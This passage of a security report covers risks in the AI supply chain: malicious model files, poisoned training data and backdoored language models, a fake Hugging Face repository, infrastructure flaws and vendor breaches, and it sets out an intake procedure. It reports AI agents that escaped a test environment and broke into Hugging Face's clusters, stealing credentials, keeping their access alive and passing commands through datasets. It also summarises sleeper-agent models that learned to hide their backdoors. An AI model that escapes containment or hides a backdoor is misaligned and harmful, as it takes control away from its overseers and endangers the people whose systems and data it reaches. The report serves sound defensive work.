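| Demonstration apps on Hugging Face | 1,239 |

A flag often means only that the file is in a risky format, so these numbers don't show that thousands of projects are running malware. One of the flagged models is a popular image-recognition model published by the well-known developer that made it. The model that appears most often in the code is a dummy that Hugging Face made for automated tests. Some code may mention a model without ever loading it, but the count also leaves out all private code.

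The way developers load the models is more worrying. In the frameworks they examined, the researchers found 533 places where a program loaded, without protection, a model flagged for pickle-type problems. In 272 of these, the loading function offered no safeguard, and in the other 261 the developer had omitted or disabled one. In none of the recurring patterns of use they found did the program check a hash or verify who had made the file. Package managers can warn developers about a known bad version, but hardly anything comparable exists for models, so the warning stays on a web page that the program doesn't access.

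Flaws also pass from a model to others built from it. One flagged text classifier has 24 descendants, and only four of them have switched to the safetensors format.

### Backdoors and poisoned data

Even if a model file contains only numbers, the model may still have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a model to read road signs correctly, except that it read a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed limit. When they retrained the model on another country's signs, the sticker still lowered its accuracy. A developer who adapts somebody else's model can therefore inherit a backdoor without seeing the data that created it.

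A publisher can train a backdoor into a model directly, and an outsider can do it by data poisoning, which means planting material in data that others will train on. Large datasets make this fairly easy because much of their content comes from websites that anyone can edit or buy. Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses, from which each user downloads the pictures afresh. Carlini and colleagues calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that for 60 dollars an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01 per cent of a dataset of 400 million images, or about 40,000 pictures.

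Recent evidence suggests that even so small a share can matter. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) describes an experiment that counted against the common assumption that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. The paper was published by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

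The researchers trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Each model got an amount of text suited to its size, about 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into that text. Each poisoned document began like an ordinary one, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

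The attack was unreliable with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and the models behaved normally when the trigger was absent. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so it should have needed over 5,000 poisoned documents if success depended on their percentage of the training data. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data. In smaller experiments on fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their percentage.

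Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want, and it does little damage. The paper leaves open whether 250 documents would be enough for something more useful to an attacker, such as inserting flaws into code, and whether the pattern continues in commercial models, which are far larger than 13 billion parameters. Few groups can check the larger models, because they would have to train one from scratch. The researchers also placed the documents in the training data themselves, while a real attacker would have to get them past a developer's selection and filtering. In some of the tests, later training on clean text weakened the backdoors. The experiment does show that a large dataset doesn't protect a model simply by diluting the poison.

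For a company that adapts existing models, the result matters most for small datasets. If a vendor delivered 50,000 labelled conversations and a few hundred were bad, a reviewer who read a random 1 per cent would see only two or three of the bad ones.

### Why the weights don't reveal a backdoor

A model's weights can't be inspected like code because training adjusts millions or billions of numbers together. A backdoor is a slight difference across many of these numbers, which mean nothing individually. Comparing the weights with an earlier version shows that something changed, but any legitimate retraining changes them too.

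Finding the trigger by trial and error is generally infeasible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible five-token triggers. Some detection methods use shortcuts that can work when the trigger is short and its effect is obvious, but a defender rarely knows in advance whether either is true.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains certain simple kinds of model can plant a backdoor that no practical test will find, even with full access to the weights. The proof doesn't cover today's language models, but it means that no one can promise a test that finds backdoors in every model.

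Further training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour persisted through the usual safety training, and training designed to provoke and remove bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to hide it better. Anthropic later reported that a simple classifier could detect from a model's internal activity when it was about to misbehave. The classifier only works once a running model has received the trigger, so it could raise an alarm during use but couldn't establish beforehand that a model is safe. The researchers had also planted the backdoors themselves and knew what they were looking for.

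### The fake OpenAI repository

Most people don't inspect the shared models and datasets they use. They choose a repository with a familiar name and many downloads, and in May 2026 an attacker exploited this habit. OpenAI had released Privacy Filter, a tool for removing private information from data. An account called Open-OSS copied its description almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script.

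HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes how the script printed fake training results to look like a real loader while fetching a command from a public text-sharing website. The attacker could change that command without touching the repository, and a scanner that examined only the repository wouldn't find the malware. On Windows, the command installed a program that stole saved passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. On other systems it failed silently.

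The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer called the numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* reported that 244,000 users had downloaded and run the malware, and wrongly attributed that estimate to HiddenLayer.

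The figure counts every request for certain files in the repository, including requests that only ask for details about a file and don't fetch it, according to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*. Hugging Face also says it doesn't remove repeat downloads by the same user. One program making four requests a second would produce about 259,000 "downloads" in 18 hours. The likes also look artificial, since 657 of the 667 accounts had names that fitted one of two automatic patterns. The number of victims is unknown, but only people who ran the script on Windows could be affected.

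The same caution applies to Düzgün's headline, which gives the number of victims as more than 2,400. The article explains that this is the number of downloads and that fewer people may have been affected.

### An intake procedure

A developer needs a routine for deciding which outside models and datasets to accept. The seven steps below are for Tarn, the invented company, which wants to use an open-weight model to sort its customers' messages.

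1. **Check the source.** Tarn's engineer should start at the publisher's own website and follow its link to the repository, because a search on the hub can lead to an imitation. The engineer should also look up which earlier models this one came from. The check can establish that the repository belongs to the organisation Tarn had in mind. It can't show that the organisation's account is still under its own control, or that its model is sound. Download counts and likes should play no part.

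2. **Fix the version.** Tarn should download one exact revision, record a hash of every file, templates and configuration included, and keep its own copy. A later change like Mir2k's then can't reach it. For a dataset, Tarn should keep the contents and not only a list of web addresses. Hashes also help after a warning. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five of Düzgün's malicious repositories by 29 November, but a matching hash revealed that one of the files was still available from Ollama, another service for downloading models. Like a pinned package, a fixed version misses later corrections, and it may have been bad from the start.

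3. **Insist on a safe format.** The engineer should take the safetensors file, delete any pickle copy, leave trust_remote_code off, and read the configuration and the chat template, which are usually short. If only a pickle file exists, someone can convert it on a disposable machine. This step removes pickle's instructions from the weights. It doesn't protect against flaws in the loader, and it reveals nothing about how the model behaves.

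4. **Scan the files.** A warning is a good reason to stop and investigate. The absence of one shows that the files contain no attack that the scanner recognises, which after the studies of 2025 and 2026 isn't worth much. A scan that is still waiting in the queue shows nothing, so the engineer should wait for it to finish. It also takes only seconds to check that the file is about the right size.

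5. **Load it in isolation.** The first loading should take place on a machine that holds no credentials, can't reach the internet and gets wiped afterwards. If the file tries to open a connection or read unrelated files, the engineer will see it in the logs. Quiet logs don't prove that the file is harmless. The malware in the fake OpenAI repository, for example, checked whether it was on a test machine. Isolation is still the most valuable step against hostile code, because malware that nobody detects will find nothing to steal. For the same reason, the model should run with few permissions once it is in service.

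6. **Test its behaviour.** Tarn should try the model on its own tasks, compare the results with the publisher's, and include harmful requests that the model ought to refuse. A test of refusals would have exposed the modified DeepSeek model at Prime Intellect. The tests need to use the exact file and template that will go into service, because researchers have built models that behave well at full precision and misbehave only after a user compresses them. If 10,000 ordinary prompts produce no bad behaviour, the rate on similar prompts is probably below 0.03 per cent. That says nothing about prompts that contain a trigger. Tarn should therefore decide what the model may do on the assumption that it could have a backdoor. A model that only sorts messages into folders can do limited damage, while one that can also send replies or run commands needs a person or a separate program to approve its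 actions.

7. **Check signatures.** To sign a model, a publisher's software makes a hash of each file, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for this in April 2025, developed with Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer. If the publisher has signed the model, Tarn should verify the signature when it downloads the files. Once the model has passed the other steps, Tarn should sign its own approved copy and have its servers refuse to load anything else. That would catch a swap like the one at Prime Intellect, provided that the intruder couldn't also reach the signing key or switch off the check. As with an SBOM, a valid signature vouches for the origin of the files and not for their quality. A publisher can sign a model with a backdoor as easily as one without, and may not know that it is there.

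## Running model hubs, shared clusters and inference software

A company that runs a model hub is much less able than a developer to turn down a suspicious package or model, because opening strangers' files is the service it offers. Hugging Face's servers read uploaded datasets so that visitors can see the first rows without downloading anything, and they run demo apps written by users. Martin Alderson, quoted in Willison (2026), wrote that the site has more interfaces than he could count that run untrusted models and code. Companies that rent out GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, face a similar problem because every customer runs its own programs on them.

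No operator can screen out every hostile job. If a service runs a million jobs a day and one in a hundred thousand is hostile, it runs ten hostile jobs a day, and its staff should assume that one is running now. Jobs also share machines, networks and keys, so a job that escapes its isolation can reach other customers' work. The damage can spread beyond those customers, as when the Fireworks breaches affected customers of Notion.

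### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an intruder had moved through several of its internal clusters (groups of servers that work together) over a weekend. Five days later, OpenAI confirmed that the intruder was a set of its models that had left a test environment. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, gives a longer account, and Schneier (2026) reprinted its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions that the models took between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts.

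| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Setting up a base outside Hugging Face |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Entering the clusters and the internal network |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data, keeping access and cleaning up |

The agents were inside Hugging Face for about two and a half of those days. On Saturday 11 July, they averaged one action every eleven seconds.

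The agents got in through the dataset workers, the programs that open uploaded datasets. They first tried to make a worker fetch cloud credentials from a web address. According to the security company Elastic, these attempts failed because the worker could contact only addresses on an approved list. The agents then used HDF5, a format for large datasets that lets one file refer to data stored in another. They uploaded a dataset that referred to files on the worker containing its settings and source code, and the server returned the contents as if they were ordinary rows. The settings included passwords and access tokens.

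The agents learned from the source code how the worker handled datasets. One field in a dataset's configuration should have been plain text, but the worker passed it to Jinja2, a tool for filling in templates, which treated it as an instruction. The agents could run their own commands by putting Python code in that field. They sent commands and collected results partly through datasets on Hugging Face's own site. The agents ran code on 41 workers, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

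A program that previews datasets needs very few permissions, but from these workers the agents could reach credentials that carried a great deal of authority. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* describes what they did with them:

- One credential let them start highly privileged programs on 11 servers. They arranged for the programs to come back if anyone deleted individual copies.
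- Another admitted outside machines to the company's private network. The agents used it to register their own devices 181 times, often under new names.
- A service that connected the clusters used one powerful credential for several of them. By stealing it, the agents became administrators in more than one cluster almost at once.

According to OpenAI, less than 13 hours passed between the first commands on a single worker and administrator-level access across several clusters.

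### What the agents reached

The following table combines the accounts of Hugging Face and OpenAI with figures from Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

| Part of Hugging Face | What the agents got | What they didn't get |
|---|---|---|
| Stores of credentials | One object containing 136 keys | Whatever they sought in 84 operations that the controls refused |
| Databases | Read access to an internal operational database | The main production database, which refused them twice |
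| Source code | Four private repositories, and permission to write to some | Any change that reached released software |
| Customers' content | Five datasets that appear to hold test challenges and solutions | Other public models, datasets, apps or packages |
| Customers' records | Technical records of searches on the dataset server | Any other customer records, as far as Hugging Face found |

Dubach points out that the figure of five datasets, often quoted as the full extent of the damage, covers only customers' content, and that finding no bulk copying in the logs doesn't prove that no data was taken. The evidence about released software is stronger because it doesn't depend on the network logs being complete. Hugging Face inspected every code repository that the agents' tokens could open and compared its published software with the expected versions.

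The agents proposed a code change to try to make Hugging Face's build pipeline run it and reveal more credentials. The two companies disagree about what happened next. Hugging Face says its controls blocked the attempt, while OpenAI says the pipeline ran and sent a signal over the network before someone closed the proposal. Both say the change never reached a release, but a pipeline that ran the agents' code even once needs a more thorough check than one that blocked it.

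Hugging Face was also fortunate that the agents weren't trying to wreck its service. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Fortune (2026) that every destructive command the agents sent to the cloud carried a setting that only simulates the command.

The clean-up still took a lot of work. iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* reports that Hugging Face replaced every credential and rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The agents had left behind harmless test code that looked like software for hiding an intruder, and staff rebuilt any machine where they couldn't tell the difference. The company also advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution, so some of the work fell on people whose data the agents never touched.

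The weaknesses were all of familiar kinds, and most of the agents' actions achieved nothing. Hugging Face thought the volume of actions made the difference. An attacker with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of success per attempt has about an 83 per cent chance of getting through at least once in 17,600 independent attempts. This is only an illustration, because many of the recorded actions were routine commands, but an operator shouldn't rely on defences that only usually work. The main production database accepted connections only from approved network addresses. That rule refused the first attempt from another address and would have kept refusing however many followed. Tarn's storage in North has no such rule.

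### Flaws copied between inference engines

An inference engine is the program that loads a model and answers requests. Large models often run as several processes that send each other messages, sometimes across several machines. Many engines send these messages with a library called ZeroMQ. Its Python version includes a function that receives a message and unpacks it with pickle, the format that can make Python run almost any command. If an engine uses this function on a connection that requires no login, anyone who can reach the connection can take over the machine.

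Oligo Security, which sells tools for detecting attacks on running software, found this mistake in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024. Over the next year its researchers found nearly the same code in engines from NVIDIA, Microsoft and several open-source projects. Developers had copied it, sometimes line by line. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and vLLM is another engine with the same flaw. Oligo published all the findings in November 2025 under the name ShadowMQ.

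| Software | State when Oligo reported |
|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | Fixed in October 2024 by replacing pickle with a plain data format |
| vLLM | Fixed in May 2025 by making a newer, safe engine the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | Fixed in May 2025 by checking that each message comes from a holder of a secret key |
| Modular Max Server | Fixed in June 2025 by replacing pickle |
| SGLang | Incomplete fixes |
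| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve, a research project | Not fixed |

These fixes aren't equally strong. Replacing pickle removes the dangerous step. NVIDIA's check keeps out strangers, but an intruder who takes over one machine in the group may find the key there and use it against the others. The vLLM fix protects only operators who moved to the new engine.

Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers. Plenty of other software uses ZeroMQ, so this total is not a count of vulnerable AI systems. Severity scores are also a poor guide to any one company's risk. The Hacker News (2025) gives two for the original Meta flaw, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10. An operator's risk depends most on whether outsiders can reach the connection.

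SGLang contained a copy of vLLM's file but didn't install vLLM, so only an inventory that lists copied code, as CISA recommends, would have shown the connection. Operators should update their engines. They should also make each engine listen only on a private network, so that the next copied flaw is much harder to reach, even if no one has found it yet.

### Exposed Ray clusters

Ray is a popular open-source program for spreading AI work across many machines. A user sends it a job and Ray runs the job's code. For years it had no login of its own, so anyone who could connect to a Ray cluster could run programs on it. Security researchers listed this as a critical flaw in 2023. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disagreed, arguing that running code is Ray's purpose and that operators are instructed to keep clusters on a trusted network.

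Anyscale described Ray accurately, but many operators didn't follow the instructions. In March 2024 Oligo reported that attackers had been taking over exposed clusters for about seven months, using them to mine cryptocurrency and steal credentials. In November 2025 it reported a second campaign, in which attackers used Ray's job system to spread from one cluster to others. By then Oligo could find more than 230,000 Ray servers on the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of its first report.

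Ray 2.52, released in late 2025, lets administrators require a secret token to log in, but they have to turn this on. Forgotten clusters from before then are therefore still open unless a firewall protects them. An operator can check whether a cluster is exposed by trying to submit a harmless job from a home internet connection.

### GPU customers on the same machine

Cloud providers often run several customers' jobs on one server, each in its own container. A container packages a program with the files it needs and hides other programs from it, but all the containers on a server share one operating-system kernel, the core program that controls the hardware. A flaw in the kernel, or in the tools that start containers, can let one customer access another's work.

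The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs, has had several such flaws. In July 2025 the cloud security company Wiz described one it called NVIDIAScape. When a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program with full control of the server. The helper accepted settings from the customer's container, including one that tells Linux to load extra code into a program. With a three-line configuration file, a customer could put hostile code in a container, name it in that setting, and have the helper run it outside the container. The attacker could then read or alter the data and models of every other customer on the server.

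NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit. Wiz estimated that 37 per cent of cloud environments had been vulnerable. A similar flaw from 2024 had needed a second fix because the first was incomplete. Customers usually can't see which version a cloud company runs, so they have to ask. An operator that separates customers only by containers should expect more flaws like these, and each time it will have to update every server before an attacker exploits the flaw.

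### Storage in newer clouds

Demand for GPUs has produced many young cloud companies that specialise in renting them. Their storage needs as much attention as their processors because customers keep weights and training data there. The largest clouds let a customer restrict an access key to one folder, one network address and a short period, and log every file read. Newer companies often advertise storage that is compatible with S3, Amazon's storage service. This usually means that the same read and write commands work, but it doesn't guarantee the same permission controls or logs. On some services, a single key may open everything in the account.

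These controls vary between companies and change often, so a customer should test them before uploading anything valuable. The customer can make a key for one folder, try to read a different folder with it, and check the logs for the failed attempt. If the key opens both folders, the customer can use a separate account for its weights or encrypt them before uploading.

Public databases of flaws help less with cloud infrastructure than with software packages. The Atlantic Council (2026), an American think tank, examined how people find, disclose and fix flaws in cloud infrastructure and judged these processes inadequate for AI's growing role. The main public databases are under severe strain, and the industry's own efforts are fragmented and voluntary. A cloud company can also fix its own service without giving customers a version number to check.

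### Treating uploads as programs

Hugging Face's workers were supposed to read data but ended up running code. An operator should therefore start by listing every program that opens an outsider's file, including those that only make previews, convert formats or scan for malware. Each should get the same precautions as a program designed to run customers' code.

The next step is to switch off features that the job doesn't need. A dataset preview doesn't need to support files that refer to other files, or templates that can evaluate instructions. Hugging Face has closed both routes the agents used, but datasets come in many formats, and no one can be sure that every such feature has been found. Elastic advises operators to watch for a worker that starts a command line or a download tool, which a program for reading data should rarely do. Elastic sells software that does this monitoring, but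 the advice is sound without its product.

### Isolating each job

A safer worker processes one customer's file on a fresh machine and is then deleted. Starting a full virtual machine for every file would be slow, so some operators use micro-VMs, small virtual machines that start in well under a second. Each has its own kernel, so a flaw like NVIDIAScape would give an attacker control of one job's micro-VM but not the server it runs on. After the July incident, OpenAI required micro-VMs for all jobs on the research system involved.

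Virtual machines use more memory than containers and make GPUs harder to share. Attackers occasionally escape from them, though less often than from containers. Deleting the machine after each job gives limited protection if attackers can get back in the same way. The agents worked from temporary environments that kept disappearing, and each time they downloaded their tools again and continued.

### Keeping credentials out of workers

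Isolation would have mattered less at Hugging Face if the workers had held nothing worth stealing. A preview worker doesn't need long-lived credentials. A separate program that never opens customers' files can give the worker a link that lets it read one file for a few minutes, then accept the finished preview. An attacker who takes over the worker then gets access to that one file, which they probably uploaded themselves.

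Cloud machines make this harder because many can request temporary credentials from an internal address, and any program on the machine may be able to make that request. Hugging Face has blocked its processing containers from reaching cloud credentials. It has also replaced shared access with narrower permissions, so a stolen key should give less access than the one that gave the agents administrator rights on several clusters.

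Splitting up keys takes work. The program that hands out links also becomes an attractive target, but it is a much smaller program to defend.

### Separating customers

Each customer should have its own storage keys and network, and at least its own virtual machine. Giving each customer a whole server separates them most reliably, but it wastes hardware. For example, a customer that needs three GPUs would leave five idle on an eight-GPU server. A reasonable compromise is to let jobs share a server only when they belong to the same customer, and to offer whole servers to customers who will pay for them.

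Operators also need to separate their own tools. A monitoring or login service that reaches every cluster can undo the separation between customers, as the connection service did at Hugging Face. Such a service should hold a different credential for each cluster, so that an intruder has to break in more than once.

### Restricting outgoing traffic

Operators can block all outgoing connections from a worker and then allow the few it needs. This makes it harder for malware to receive instructions or send out stolen data. OpenAI did this on its research system after the incident, starting by denying all outgoing traffic.

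A list of approved sites offers less protection if anyone can post on those sites. At Hugging Face, the agents used public text-sharing sites, which such a list would have blocked, but they also passed messages through datasets on Hugging Face itself, which its own workers need to reach. The rule should therefore limit what a worker may do as well as where it may connect. For example, a preview worker could be allowed to read its assigned dataset and write one preview, but not to create or edit datasets.

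Strict network rules break customers' jobs, which download packages and models from all over the internet. A cloud that blocked all these downloads would soon lose its customers. An operator can apply strict rules to its own workers and let each customer set the rules for its own jobs.

### Confidential computing

None of these measures stops the operator from reading what its customers run. Confidential computing is meant to prevent that. The processor encrypts a job's memory with a key that the server's owner can't read, so an administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's powers, sees only scrambled data. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have supported this since the H100, and they encrypt the data that passes between the main processor and the GPU.

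The customer also needs to know that the protection is on, so the chip signs a report, called an attestation, which includes a hash of the software that has started. The customer's own system checks the report and only then sends the key that decrypts the weights. If the customer also checks a hash of the model, it can detect a swap like the one at Prime Intellect. RAND's 2024 report recommends confidential computing for weights in use.

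Confidential computing can have little effect on speed. In a 2024 benchmark of language models on H100s, Phala, which sells confidential computing, measured a slowdown of less than 7 per cent for most typical requests and almost none for the largest models. Most of the delay came from encrypting data on its way to and from the GPU, so jobs that move more data can slow down more. But older GPUs don't support confidential computing, and the operator's staff can no longer look inside a job to find out why it has failed or whether it is mining cryptocurrency.

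Confidential computing protects a program from the machine it runs on, but not from hostile input. If Hugging Face's dataset workers had used it, the agents' code would have run inside the protected memory, next to the passwords.

Confidential computing offers limited protection against an attacker with physical access to the server. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device placed between a server's processor and its memory. With equipment costing less than $1,000, they extracted secret keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD systems and forged attestations, including ones that would make an unprotected GPU job look protected. Intel and AMD say that their products aren't designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. Confidential computing therefore protects well against a remote intruder or a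 curious administrator, but much less well against a data-centre owner or a state that can send someone into the building.

Tarn would benefit most from using this protection at its inference provider, which keeps a copy of the weights on machines rented from another company. If the slowdown there is 7 per cent, Tarn needs about 7.5 per cent more GPU time to serve the same customers, but an intruder at either company would find it much harder to copy the weights. Before paying for the protection, Tarn should ask who will check the attestations, because if nobody does, the provider could switch it off without Tarn noticing.

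## Giving vendors and business partners access

Confidential computing could protect the weights while Tarn's inference provider runs them, but vendors usually hold other things that an attacker can use:

- Keys that the customer issued so that the vendor could fetch data, and keys to other services that the customer stored with the vendor so that its jobs could use them.
- Copies of data, such as training examples and customers' conversations.
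- Weights, if the vendor trains or runs models.
- A route back into the customer's systems, such as an account on a support tool or a script like the one Tarn's data vendor supplies.

Some vendors hold so many customers' keys that thieves attack them for the keys alone. Braintrust, whose software tests and monitors AI applications, disclosed a breach in May 2026 that may have exposed the keys its customers use to reach AI models. Security Affairs' *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* reports one confirmed victim and three more customers with suspicious jumps in usage. Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security told SecurityWeek that the keys probably belonged to firms such as Dropbox, Stripe and Notion. In November, *Security Disclosure* (Allam, 2026) announced that an intruder had read customers' environment variables at Trigger.dev, which runs background jobs for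 developers. Developers often keep keys in these variables, which are settings a program reads when it runs.

A breach at a vendor can help attackers even if the vendor has no credentials for the developer's systems. OpenAI stopped using the analytics company Mixpanel after a breach there may have exposed names, email addresses and user IDs of people who use OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI warned that criminals could use these details to write convincing fake messages.

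### Selling stolen access to models

Thieves steal keys to AI models so they can sell the access, a practice security companies call LLMjacking. The reseller's customers send requests through an underground gateway, and the key's owner gets the bill. Greig, citing Google and its breach-investigation subsidiary Mandiant, reports that some groups now specialise in breaking in and leave the resale to others, and that individual victims were charged more than $100,000 in a day. At some organisations, the total reached $1 million before they revoked the access.

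Companies that hire Mandiant have probably lost more than most victims. But even a small company can limit the damage by capping daily spending on each key. A thief who spends $100,000 a day runs up a $1 million bill in ten days, and a $500 daily cap would limit that bill to $5,000. The cap will also cut off real customers on a busy day, so someone needs the authority to raise it quickly.

### Two breaches at Fireworks

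Fireworks runs and adapts open-weight models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that somebody was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) explains that, in a limited number of accounts, the intruder had read environment variables from evaluation jobs, which test customers' models. The variables included keys and tokens that customers had stored as secrets. Fireworks said at the time that it had no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets.

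On 9 November, after an investigation with the security company Palo Alto Networks, Fireworks said the early-October breach was more serious than it had first reported. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprint from Bloomberg, reports that the breach had also reached billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". Customers had therefore spent a month believing that their models and datasets were probably safe. When a company reports "no evidence" early in an investigation, it often just hasn't finished looking.

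By then the intruder had also got into Fireworks's research machines, on 24 October, through the cloud company that hosted them. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that this breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customers' data.

The phrase "incomplete models" is ambiguous in a way that matters to anyone who keeps weights at a provider. It could mean that the intruder got only some of a finished model's files, in which case the model probably won't work. It could also mean a copy saved partway through training, which will run and may be nearly as good as the final version. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) describes the weights in Chinese as "unfinished", which fits the second meaning, though this may just be a translation choice. Accounts also differ on when the intruder reached the models. Bloomberg connects them with the early-October breach, while *Notion-AI-Chats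 beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (Cornelißen, 2026) connects them with 24 October. A customer that had weights at Fireworks should assume that either breach could have exposed them.

### From a read-only key to a tampered extension

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, used Fireworks to train and run models. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces how an intruder got from Fireworks to Cursor's own users:

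1. Cursor had issued an access key to Fireworks. The intruder obtained it there.
2. The key opened a shared storage folder containing coding-agent traces, which are records of what users asked an AI agent to do and how it did it. Most were from 2025. They came from sessions where the user hadn't turned on Privacy Mode, so Cursor was allowed to use them for training.
3. A few of the traces contained credentials that nobody had removed.
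4. Some of those credentials opened online tools that Cursor used internally, presumably because Cursor's engineers use their own product. The intruder found archived source code, support emails and more credentials there, including some that users had sent to the support team.
5. One of the stolen credentials let the intruder change the cache behind Cursor's extension marketplace, where users download add-ons. On 29 October the intruder put altered copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, into the cache.

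Cursor removed the altered copies after about 11 hours. At most 5,000 users had requested the affected versions that day, but the number who ran the malware is unknown. Anthropic hadn't published the altered copies, and they didn't appear in Open VSX, the public registry that supplies the marketplace, so anyone who checked the extension there would have found nothing wrong.

The breach began with a key that could only read files. A thief who can read a folder can also use any passwords in it, so read-only access is riskier than companies often assume. The label "training data" on a map would have hidden this path, much as it could hide the conversion script on Tarn's diagram. The intruder needed only a few working keys, and found them even though the traces exposed keys from fewer than 0.01 per cent of customers.

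The attack went no further because Cursor releases its own app from a separate code-hosting system, which the intruder never reached, and the stolen material included none of Cursor's signing keys. Otherwise, the malware might have gone out to every user as an official update.

### Uber and Notion

The intruder took Uber's data directly, using the provider's credentials to read it in the cloud on 7 October, according to Lilly's *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (2026). The data included images of driving licences, with names, addresses and dates of birth, and the breach affected 149,346 people. Early reports gave a much smaller figure. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) counted about 7,870 people from notices in three states.

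Fireworks told Uber about the problem on 9 October, and Uber cut the connection immediately. Deccan Chronicle's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen In Data Breach* (2026) reports that investigators established on 13 October that the intruder had read Uber's data. Fireworks had noticed the misuse of its credentials on 6 October, a day before the theft from Uber. If both companies' dates are right and they describe the same intrusion, an immediate warning might have prevented the theft. Fireworks may not have known yet which customers were at risk, which is a good reason to require vendors to report suspicions as well as confirmed thefts.

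Notion used Fireworks to classify its customers' AI conversations, for a feature that shows companies how they use AI. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) gives this timeline:

| Date in November | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 | Fireworks warns Notion that intruders have accessed a small dataset, which turns out to be artificial test data |
| 3 | By morning, Notion has disconnected its systems from Fireworks |
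| 4 | Notion deletes all its data at Fireworks |
| 6 | Fireworks warns that the intruders may have accessed customers' data as well |
| 8 | Fireworks confirms which data they accessed, and Notion finds chat transcripts in it |
| 9 | Notion contacts the affected customers |

Fewer than 1 per cent of Notion's workspaces were affected, and most of their transcripts had no label showing who wrote them. But people type names and passwords into chats, so Notion advised affected customers to change any credentials they had pasted in.

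Notion says its contract barred Fireworks from keeping the transcripts. Notion wrote on its help page, quoted by Cornelißen, that it had learned "that data was retained". Fireworks's chief executive, Lin Qiao, said the company's no-retention setting is off by default and doesn't delete batch files that a customer uploaded earlier. Customers have to delete those themselves, according to EconoTimes' *Fireworks’ Enterprise ZDR Setting Leaves Existing Batch Files in Place* (2026). Both companies could be right, because a contract doesn't change a product's settings. Somebody at the customer has to check that the settings match the contract.

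David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three companies' losses. Several other questions also remain open.

| Company | What it has stated | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | A criminal group was behind the early-October breach, and live inference traffic wasn't affected | How the intruder got the internal credentials, and whose models were exposed |
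| Cursor | The attack began with Fireworks's key, and the last attempt, on 1 November, failed | When the intruder first used the key |
| Uber | It has found no misuse of the stolen data, according to Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026) | Who now has the licence images |
| Notion | Nobody breached its own systems | Whether the no-retention setting was on, and which breach exposed the transcripts |

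### Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview

Outsiders can also use a model through a vendor without stealing a copy of it. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited access to selected partners, for defensive security work, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Two weeks later, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since.

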